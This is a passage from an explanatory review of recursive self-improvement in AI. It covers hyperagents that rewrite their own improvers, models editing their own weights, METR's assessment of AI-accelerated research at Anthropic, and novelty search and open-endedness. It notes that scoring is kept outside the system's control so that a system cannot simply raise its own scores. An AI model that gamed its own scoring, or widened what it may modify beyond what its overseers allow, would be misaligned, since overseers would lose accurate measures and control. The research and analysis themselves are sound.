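To measure whether such changes help with an unfamiliar task, they introduced a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver *M* starts from a solver *A* and may produce up to *k* new solvers. A validation set, separate from the test tasks, determines which is the best, $A^{*}_{k}$. The score is

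$$\text{imp@}k = \text{test score}(A^{*}_{k}) - \text{test score}(A).$$

*M* cannot change itself during this test, so the score measures how good it already is. The test used the mathematical grading tasks, which none of the transferred improvers had worked on before, and *k* was 50.

The original improver had an imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0–0.130). Hyperagents transferred from the runs on papers and robots reached 0.630 (0.540–0.630), while agents transferred in the same way from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine remained at 0.0. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the two parts of the hyperagents separately, the improver alone gave 0.620 and the solver alone 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver.

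This is the best evidence in the paper that the system improved its improver, not just its solver. But the starting solver for grading also scored zero because of its output format, so part of the 0.630 again comes from producing an answer that the scoring program could read. An improver that habitually checks earlier results would find this fault almost at once, and a person could have given the first improver the same habit with one more sentence. The reported comparisons do not include an improver that a person had customised for grading, so we don't know how much of the advantage would remain against one.

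The results also don't show which features of the improvers mattered. Zhang and colleagues credit features such as memory and performance tracking because they found them in the transferred code, but the experiment transferred each improver as a whole.

In a different test, Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred improver an existing, working grader called ProofAutoGrader to start from, so formatting was no longer an issue. ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the test tasks, and after 200 rounds the best new version scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader recognised more of the partly correct solutions that ProofAutoGrader had marked as simply right or wrong, but it recognised fewer of the fully correct ones. Zhang and colleagues write that what the improvers learned in one domain speeds up learning in another, but acknowledge that they have not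 established self-accelerating improvement.

### Moving the fixed boundary

Hyperagents could not change the foundation model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system has some such limit, if only its hardware. Self-reference therefore expands what a system can change without removing the limit. Keeping the scoring outside the system's control prevents it from simply raising its own scores. Lenat protected part of EURISKO for a similar reason.

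In a preliminary experiment, they moved the boundary further and let the latest hyperagent rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice. In every run, the system soon replaced it with variants of a known method, in which an agent's value is

$$\text{score} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}},$$

where *n* is the number of its children, *N* the total number of children and *c* a weight. With 99 children in all, the square root is about 2.1 for an agent that has none and 0.68 for an agent that has nine, so the rule favours agents that the search has neglected. Some versions also explored more widely when progress slowed.

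The average test score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule people had written. None of these differences was significant. The system had rediscovered a respectable method, but its additions made the rule complicated and sensitive to its settings. The system also did not consistently settle on a good rule.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, divided the work differently, between two agents. Their system designs optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. One agent edits the optimiser's code, and the other edits both agents' instructions. The system stores each optimiser in a tree and can return to an earlier one, but in the published pseudocode each new version of an agent overwrites the last. A bad change to the second agent would therefore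 stay until that agent repaired it.

Yu and colleagues report that after 100 rounds the optimisers beat human-designed ones on three families of problems. An optimiser's score is the share of the distance it covers from the starting value to the best possible value. The researchers trained the final optimiser for longer than the candidates and tested it more often, but apparently on the same test problems that had guided the search, so the results may be somewhat too high.

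### Changing the weights

All these improvers since 2023 rely on foundation models whose weights stay the same. Better instructions and tools help an improver use the model's ability but don't change the ability itself. To do that as well, the system has to change the weights.

Training usually changes a model's weights by applying a fixed rule to examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model write its own training examples from new information. The model may also choose training settings, such as the step size. Ordinary training then changes the weights. The model therefore controls part of its improver, but it does not change the human-written rule that turns examples into new weights.

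Direct weight editing changes a model without training it. The editor examines the model's weights and writes a program that replaces some of them. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab described such an experiment in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 2 November 2026. A large model examined a small one that tended to repeat itself endlessly, traced the fault to one direction in the small model's internal states, and weakened that direction in two layers. The editor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. It could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats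 itself.

In that work, a different and much stronger model did the editing. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a preprint of 16 November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights. In each session, the model received its marked answers to practice mathematics problems and could write Python code that read and replaced its weights. The software blocked training. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

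One available tool weakens whatever a layer writes in a chosen direction. If *W* is the table of weights that produces the layer's output and *u* is a direction of length 1, the new table is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W.$$

Suppose the output is (4, 3), the direction is (1, 0) and α is 0.05. The output becomes (3.8, 3), which is 5% smaller along the first axis and otherwise the same.

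In one session, the model found that about 80% of its practice answers had hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers to find a direction that separated the two groups. Edits to a late layer made performance worse, so it tried layer 8 instead, where it weakened this direction by 5%. Its score rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on its own practice tests, but only from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 new problems. The practice tests had a much lower length limit, so unfinished answers were a bigger problem there. The model had also used some of the practice problems to find the edit.

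Fan and colleagues then added an outside check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. In the eight sessions they report with this check, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. These edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points on new problems, though the first gain was not significant. The best edit, which raised the score from 57.2% to 63.8%, added 0.5 to a number in every layer of one type. That number helps set how quickly earlier text fades from the layer's memory.

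The 6.6-point gain is very unlikely to be luck, even though this was the best of several sessions, because the test compared eight answers for each of the 490 problems. But the model may not have become much better at mathematics. Answers that ran out of space counted as wrong, and fewer ran out after the edit. In some examples, the original model had found the result and then repeated one sentence until it reached the limit, so the edit lets it use ability it already had.

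Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate, and the best version contains only the last edit. If the sessions had no influence on one another, three different gains would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

For the same reason, the experiment did not test how well an edited model could edit itself. The unedited model did all the reasoning in every session, and its edits affected only the copy it was testing. As far as The Rio Times could establish by 26 November, no other group had repeated the experiment.

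Smaller models of the same family failed. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, and most of its code didn't run. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing afterwards, and withdrew its edits at the end of the session. The 9-billion model also made random changes and submitted one that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. It had tested this edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the test couldn't reveal a drop in its score.

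Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears only in larger models. The methods clearly differed, since only the 27-billion-parameter model measured its own internal states and acted on its test results. But under the same limit on answer length as the others, it withdrew its edit and also ended without an improvement. Its successful sessions used a shorter limit, which left time for more tests. More tests might also help a smaller model, although random changes to the weights would be a poor starting point.

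In a second task, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by filling eight rows of one weight table with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The researchers asked the undamaged model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. After several wrong guesses, it compared the largest weight in each table with the typical one and found a table in layer 30 where the ratio was 1,397. It cut the extreme values in that table and 19 others, after which the copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. Changing only the table in layer 30 would have given 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but repaired too much. A model with this damage would have had to diagnose itself using weights that solved none of the test problems.

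## Whether improvements build on one another

A system that can improve itself, or even rewrite its own improver, may still run out of improvements, but in 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect each improvement to lead to another. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good predicted that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

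For improvements to build on one another, each must make the next at least as easy to obtain as the last. The obvious improvements usually come first, so as the machine becomes a better designer, the remaining improvements also become harder to find.

### Compounding and fading gains

If a system gets 20% better in each of ten rounds, it ends up with 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times its starting ability. If the first gain is 20% but each later gain is half the one before, it ends up with 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × … ≈ 1.46 times its starting ability, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

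Early on, the two cases look much the same. If both systems start by solving 30% of their tasks and the score rises in proportion to ability, they solve about 43% and 40% after two rounds, a difference that chance can easily produce on 60 tasks. Later, the score can no longer rise in proportion to ability, because 6.2 times 30% is more than 100%. Even a system whose ability keeps compounding will then show shrinking gains.

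Steady gains of 20% are not yet an explosion, because the rounds might take equally long. Suppose the first takes six months, each 20% gain in ability makes the system work 20% faster, and each improvement takes *d* times as much work as the last. The length of a round then changes by the factor

$$\frac{t_{n+1}}{t_n} = \frac{d}{1.2}.$$

If the work does not get harder (*d* = 1), the rounds take 6 months, 5 months, 4.2 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into three years. Something the formula leaves out, such as the speed of the hardware, would stop the process before then. If *d* is 1.3, each round takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes about a year. The rounds get shorter only when *d* is below 1.2.

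Experiments with self-programming agents haven't established what *d* is. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the next changes, and the improvers from hyperagents helped on an unfamiliar task, but neither result shows that later gains came more easily than earlier ones.

### Judging a version by its descendants

For improvements to build on one another, the search has to start from versions that lead to further improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine was built on the assumption that a good score on coding tasks was a sign of such a version. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement, which they call metaproductivity.

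One version might score a few points higher by adding a special case that makes the code harder to change. Another might add clearer error messages, which solve no extra tasks but help the improver find the next fault.

Their system therefore rates a version by its clade, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating combines the descendants' benchmark results. Suppose version A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its three children solve 5, 6 and 7. Version B solves only 9, but its children solve 11, 12 and 13. A's own score is higher, at 60% against B's 45%. Pooling the children's attempts gives 30% for A and 60% for B, so B is the better place to look for the next version.

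The rating resembles the target theorem of the Gödel machine, in which the value of a change also depends on everything that follows from it. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced, and a new version has no descendants yet.

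The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat earlier methods on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot and used fewer hours of processor time. Wang and colleagues also took an agent developed on SWE-bench Verified with the small model GPT-5 mini and ran it on SWE-bench Lite with the larger GPT-5. It matched the best officially checked human-designed agents. This shows that the agent's design works with another model, but it is weaker evidence for unfamiliar kinds of work, because SWE-bench Lite comes from the same collection of problem reports as SWE-bench Verified.

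Choosing a good parent does not determine what to change in it, and the Polyglot results in *Mendel Gödel Machine* suggest that better diagnosis of failures can matter a great deal.

### What it costs to check a change

The cost of checking limits how many rounds a system can run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, each task attempt cost nearly $6, and the whole run averaged about $275 per round.

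In the comparison between the Mendel and Huxley-Gödel Machines, each system could make only about eight task attempts per change. For an agent that solves 40% of its tasks, a score from eight attempts has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Combining results across a clade makes better use of so few attempts, but it can't show whether a single change helped. ELITE needed no task attempts, but it accepted some harmful changes.

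As gains shrink, they also become more expensive to confirm. Under the formula behind the Statistical Gödel Machine, the number of test examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many examples. With the error rates used earlier, a first gain of 20 points takes about 590 examples. If the gain halves each round, the fifth is 1.25 points and takes about 151,000. At $6 an attempt, the cost rises from about $3,500 to about $906,000, even if only the new version has to attempt the tasks. A system could therefore keep producing real improvements after they had become too expensive to confirm.

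A better improver may propose changes faster, but each change still has to be tested, and the test won't necessarily take fewer resources. At a company that trains foundation models, the test may be a training run on thousands of chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

People at AI companies use current models to help improve the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside evidence of how fast this work is going. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models.

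METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

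METR's main conclusion is that, on well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence is mainly a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three models from 2026 that Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa, the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these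 assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

A rise in scores could also come from more computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that, allowing for that jump, the speed-up is only about 1.4. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility for an early version of Mythos but found no reliable compute figures to test it.

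METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. The later, unreleased models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But readers can't check the compute figures, and three more models are not much evidence for a trend.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be so, but METR says Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason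 is plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The doubling therefore rests partly on measurement and partly on a judgement that outsiders have to take on trust.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain and thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

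The interviews give some idea of how AI helps. As Brinsa reports, one researcher recalled that testing an idea could mean up to two days of programming, so staff left some experiments out, whereas now they try many more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, where staff voted with emoji, they put their own work at about 12 times as productive as it would have been without AI. This was double the figure of a few months earlier with a weaker model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

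There is good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff had in mind its earlier findings that people overestimate the benefit.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years before. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic also measures how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. This speedup rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview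 in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited these figures.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, but both assumptions are in doubt. Others at METR disagree.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Doubling the rate of progress need not lead to an explosion. If progress that used to take two years now takes one, and continues to take one, it is faster but no longer accelerating. In an explosion, the next two years' worth of progress would have to take perhaps six months, and the two years' worth after that three months. So far there is only one measured change of pace, and it is consistent with both possibilities.

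Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the doubling requires. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in models comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to make up the whole difference. With *c* for the old growth from compute and *s* for the old growth from methods, the methods must improve faster by a factor of

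$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}.$$

This is 3 if the two used to contribute equally and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not be the whole cause.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}.$$

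Without extra experiment compute, doubling the progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New methods also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore suggests that researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

She notes that this is close to the figure of twelve times from the staff polls. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the polls are unreliable and the equal weights are a convenient assumption. If labour had a weight of two-thirds and experiments one-third, the range of 4 to 9 would become about 2.8 to 5.2.

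The same model makes Good's condition stricter. If an improvement lets researchers work 20% faster but they have no more computing power for experiments, progress speeds up by a factor of only √1.2, or about 9.5%. The rounds then get shorter only if each improvement takes less than 9.5% more work than the one before, rather than 20%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, introduces a paper that models whether real feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. The answer depends mainly on how far labour can replace experiments and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

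METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or better methods would seriously slow Anthropic in the next twelve months. It was not confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of these bottlenecks.

Some former sceptics have changed their minds. In April 2026, Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do four hours of work in every hour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Rodriguez reports that after METR's assessment, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

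### Helping with research and running it

Unlike Good's machine, which designs its own successor, AI at Anthropic mostly assists the people who design the next model. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, though there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

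This difference limits the speed-up. Even if AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the researcher would be at most five times as fast. To become twelve times as fast at the same mix of work, a researcher would have to hand over at least eleven-twelfths of it, or about 92%. If an AI also chose the experiments and judged their results, the only remaining limit would be how long the experiments take.

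Anthropic tries to track this shift. In September 2026 it said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model can also lead a quarter of the work without making any of the decisions that determine how good the next model will be.

It is also unclear what counts as the "self" in self-improvement here. In the Darwin Gödel Machine it is the agent's code, which the agent edits and then runs. Claude helps build a different model, with new weights, and doesn't itself get better. One could instead say that Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, models and computers, is improving itself. But then the gains from hiring and buying chips also count as self-improvement, and in that sense companies improved themselves long before AI. Good's argument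 can still apply to such a mixture if the models' share of the work grows quickly enough to make up for the parts that don't speed up.

Anthropic avoids this question in its safety policy by setting a threshold for the rate of progress. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two, which METR calculated as 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

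In early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the statement referred to future models, and the company had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold. Rodriguez reports that a later filing says Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that the company is still evaluating the implications.

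## Searching without a fixed goal

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call such intermediate results stepping stones in *Abandoning Objectives*, and argue that a score for closeness to the goal often fails to reward them.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. One of their examples is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when one pulls them apart. To get free, one first has to push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score is for deciding which way to go.

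### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the score. It is an evolutionary method, in which programs reproduce with small random changes and those with higher scores reproduce more. A program's score depends on how much its behaviour *x* differs from the most similar behaviours so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

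Here μ₁, …, μₖ are the *k* nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours that were very unusual when they appeared.

In the main experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot's sensors measured its distance from the walls and showed the direction of the goal. The robot's behaviour was defined as the point it had reached when time ran out, and the distance between two behaviours was the square of the distance between their end points. If *k* is 3 and a robot stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest predecessors, its score is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 10, 10 and 20 units from its nearest predecessors, scores 200, even if the corridor leads away from the goal. As more robots stop in that corridor, the score for stopping there falls.

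Lehman and Stanley compared this score with random scores and with a score for ending close to the goal, and changed nothing else. In the hard maze, several dead ends lead close to the goal, while the real route first goes through places that are further away. The table gives how many runs produced a robot that could reach the goal.

| Score | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
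| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

So in the hard maze, scoring by closeness worked no better than assigning random scores. In the medium maze it worked, but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 when scoring by novelty.

The advantage was smaller when the task was to make a two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, the best robots covered 4.04 metres on average with novelty search and 2.88 metres when scored on distance. Scoring distance can reward falling as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. With novelty search, once the robots have tried the various ways of falling, they can do something new only by staying upright.

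The experiments still depended partly on a goal. Lehman and Stanley chose to describe each robot by its end point, and the task was to reach a certain point. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The measure of difference therefore has to reflect some knowledge of what matters.

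### Where the advantage disappears

Lehman and Stanley also removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100, not a significant difference. A robot inside the maze has to get better at avoiding walls to reach new places, but one outside can just head in a slightly different direction.

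A large number of possible behaviours is not enough to cause this failure. In another test in the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, which allows far more behaviours, and novelty search did about as well as before. They suggest this is because their method starts with small networks and adds parts gradually, so simple, regular behaviours appear before chaotic ones. It seems to matter more whether doing something new requires a useful ability.

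Novelty alone is usually a poor guide in the space of all programs, because a self-programming agent can always write a program unlike any before it, for instance one that prints a different number. Practical systems therefore combine novelty with a measure of success, as Weng and colleagues do when they choose parents. Lehman and Stanley expected such combinations to help. They cite maze experiments by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, but also rewarding closeness to the goal led to more exact ones.

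### PowerPlay

Novelty search varies the solutions to a task that a person has set. A machine can also vary the task. Schmidhuber's OOPS learned the Towers of Hanoi only after he had given it easier tasks to practise on, and his *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a system that invents its own. Let *s*ᵢ₋₁ be the solver after *i* − 1 rounds, and *T*₁, …, *T*ᵢ₋₁ the tasks it has learned. Round *i* has three steps:

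1. Generate a program and give it a limited time to write a new task *T*, with a way of checking the solution, and a modified solver *q*.
2. Check that *s*ᵢ₋₁ cannot solve *T*, and that *q* can solve *T* and all of *T*₁, …, *T*ᵢ₋₁.
3. If the check succeeds, store *T* as *T*ᵢ and *q* as *s*ᵢ. If not, try another program.

Inventing tasks as well as solutions can make the search easier, because a fixed task may be far beyond the solver, while there is often some simple task that it can't yet do but could quickly learn. PowerPlay can divide time among candidates much as Levin's search does, so it tends to find tasks and changes to the solver that are short to describe and quick to check. Copying an input to the output may count as a new task at first, but no task of that kind will count once the solver can copy any input. Doing an old task with less time or memory can also count as a new task.

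Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tried this on two small problems. In one, a neural network labelled the points of a square 0 or 1. Each new task was to flip the label of some point, unless the search first found a way to simplify the network. The boundaries between the labels were nearly straight at first and became more curved as the list of tasks grew. The labels had no meaning, so the network became more complex without learning anything about the world.

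In the other experiment, a network with 1,120 connections moved a small window across a photograph of the city of Lugano. The search generated a set of input numbers on which the network did not halt within the time allowed, and then changed a few weights at random. If the network then halted, its final internal state became the target for those inputs, and every later version had to reproduce it. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system learned 67 new sequences of movements. It also found 273 ways to simplify the network or make it more efficient, for a total of 340 tasks.

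Each attempt could change up to 15 weights, but the successful ones changed only 2.9 on average. A typical task used about 600 connections, so a new skill relied mostly on existing weights. Srivastava and colleagues explain the small changes by the time needed to recheck old tasks. Changing only a few weights affects fewer old tasks, and only the affected tasks need another test, so the time for each round doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of skills.

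The experiments included no tasks set by a person. Srivastava and colleagues compare their system to a baby whose play helps it learn from a teacher later, but they leave it to future work to test whether such practice helps. The rules do not require a task to be worth learning, so the network, like a robot walking away from the open maze, could satisfy them indefinitely with useless movements.

### Curiosity as a reward

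Schmidhuber had worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s. In his theory, an agent earns a reward for improving its ability to predict or compress what it has experienced:

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Here *h* is the record of everything the agent has observed and done, and *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits needed to store that record using the predictor *p*. The agent's predictor is $p_{\text{old}}$ before learning and $p_{\text{new}}$ after. A good predictor compresses the record well because little more than the predictor's mistakes needs to be stored.

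Suppose the agent observes 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Until it notices the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Afterwards it may need only 30, so its reward is the 970 bits saved. It gets no further reward for the same pattern. A record of 1,000 coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it, so the agent never gets a reward for it, whereas an agent rewarded only for surprise could watch coin tosses forever.

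Under the formula, the agent would also gain nothing by walking in yet another direction across the open field outside the maze once it had learned how its direction determines where it ends up. But something can be learnable without being important, and the formula would reward the agent as much for learning a wallpaper pattern as for learning a law of physics if both saved the same number of bits.

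An ideal curious agent would plan its actions to maximise its total future progress, but this takes far too much computation. PowerPlay is an approximation that uses less computation by accepting the first new task it can learn. It also stores old tasks and retests them, which prevents the agent from forgetting earlier skills as it learns new ones.

### Open-endedness and the observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, use similar ideas to define an open-ended system. The system produces a sequence of results, such as designs, programs or strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting result *T* after seeing the results up to *t*. The system is open-ended for this observer if its results are both novel and learnable:

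$$\text{novel: for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

$$\text{learnable: for all } t < t' < T,\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over chance. Suppose an engineer studies a series of aircraft designs from such a system and tries to predict later ones. The errors might look like this:

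| Designs studied | Error on design 4 | Error on design 5 | Error on design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The errors increase from left to right because later designs are harder to predict, which makes the series novel. The series is also learnable because studying more designs improves the predictions, so the errors decrease from top to bottom.

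Random noise on a television fails the test because an observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels of noise, each switch may bring something new, but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether the same system is open-ended can depend on the observer. A mouse may find the aircraft designs new but can't learn from them. A being that already knew far more about aircraft would understand them all and find nothing new. A person can also stop being a suitable observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine somebody reading ever more difficult Wikipedia articles. The articles remain learnable only until the reader starts to forget the early ones, since an article on calculus is hard to follow for someone who has forgotten what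 a derivative is. A machine with a larger memory might find such a series open-ended long after people could no longer follow it. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers where safety is concerned.

Strictly, the definition of open-endedness requires an endless sequence, which nobody can observe, so researchers can say only that a system has been open-ended for some period. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, showed little that was new after about a month.

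A system with a fixed goal can still meet the definition. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that they could learn from, even though its only goal was to win. Such a system can find new strategies endlessly if its opponent improves too, as AlphaGo's did when it played against itself.

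Asking a person to judge every result would be much too slow, so Hughes and colleagues suggest building a stand-in for the human observer into the system. They think foundation models can serve this purpose because their training data contain so much of what people have found worth writing about. In OMNI, a 2023 system by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, a language model helps choose which tasks an agent practises. Progress alone is a poor guide to that choice because an agent can make progress on endless trivial variations of one task, so the model filters out tasks that a person would probably find boring. Voyager, also from 2023, used a language model to propose its next tasks in the computer game Minecraft and stored the programs that worked in a library of skills.

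This makes novelty much more useful in large spaces, but it also makes the search depend on the model's preferences. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) warn that such a model may not share human values, and the system may then produce results that are new but uninformative or misleading.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* why open-ended search is hard to steer. People training an image classifier can reward the accurate labels they want, but the designer of an open-ended search can only guess which conditions will lead to something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy.

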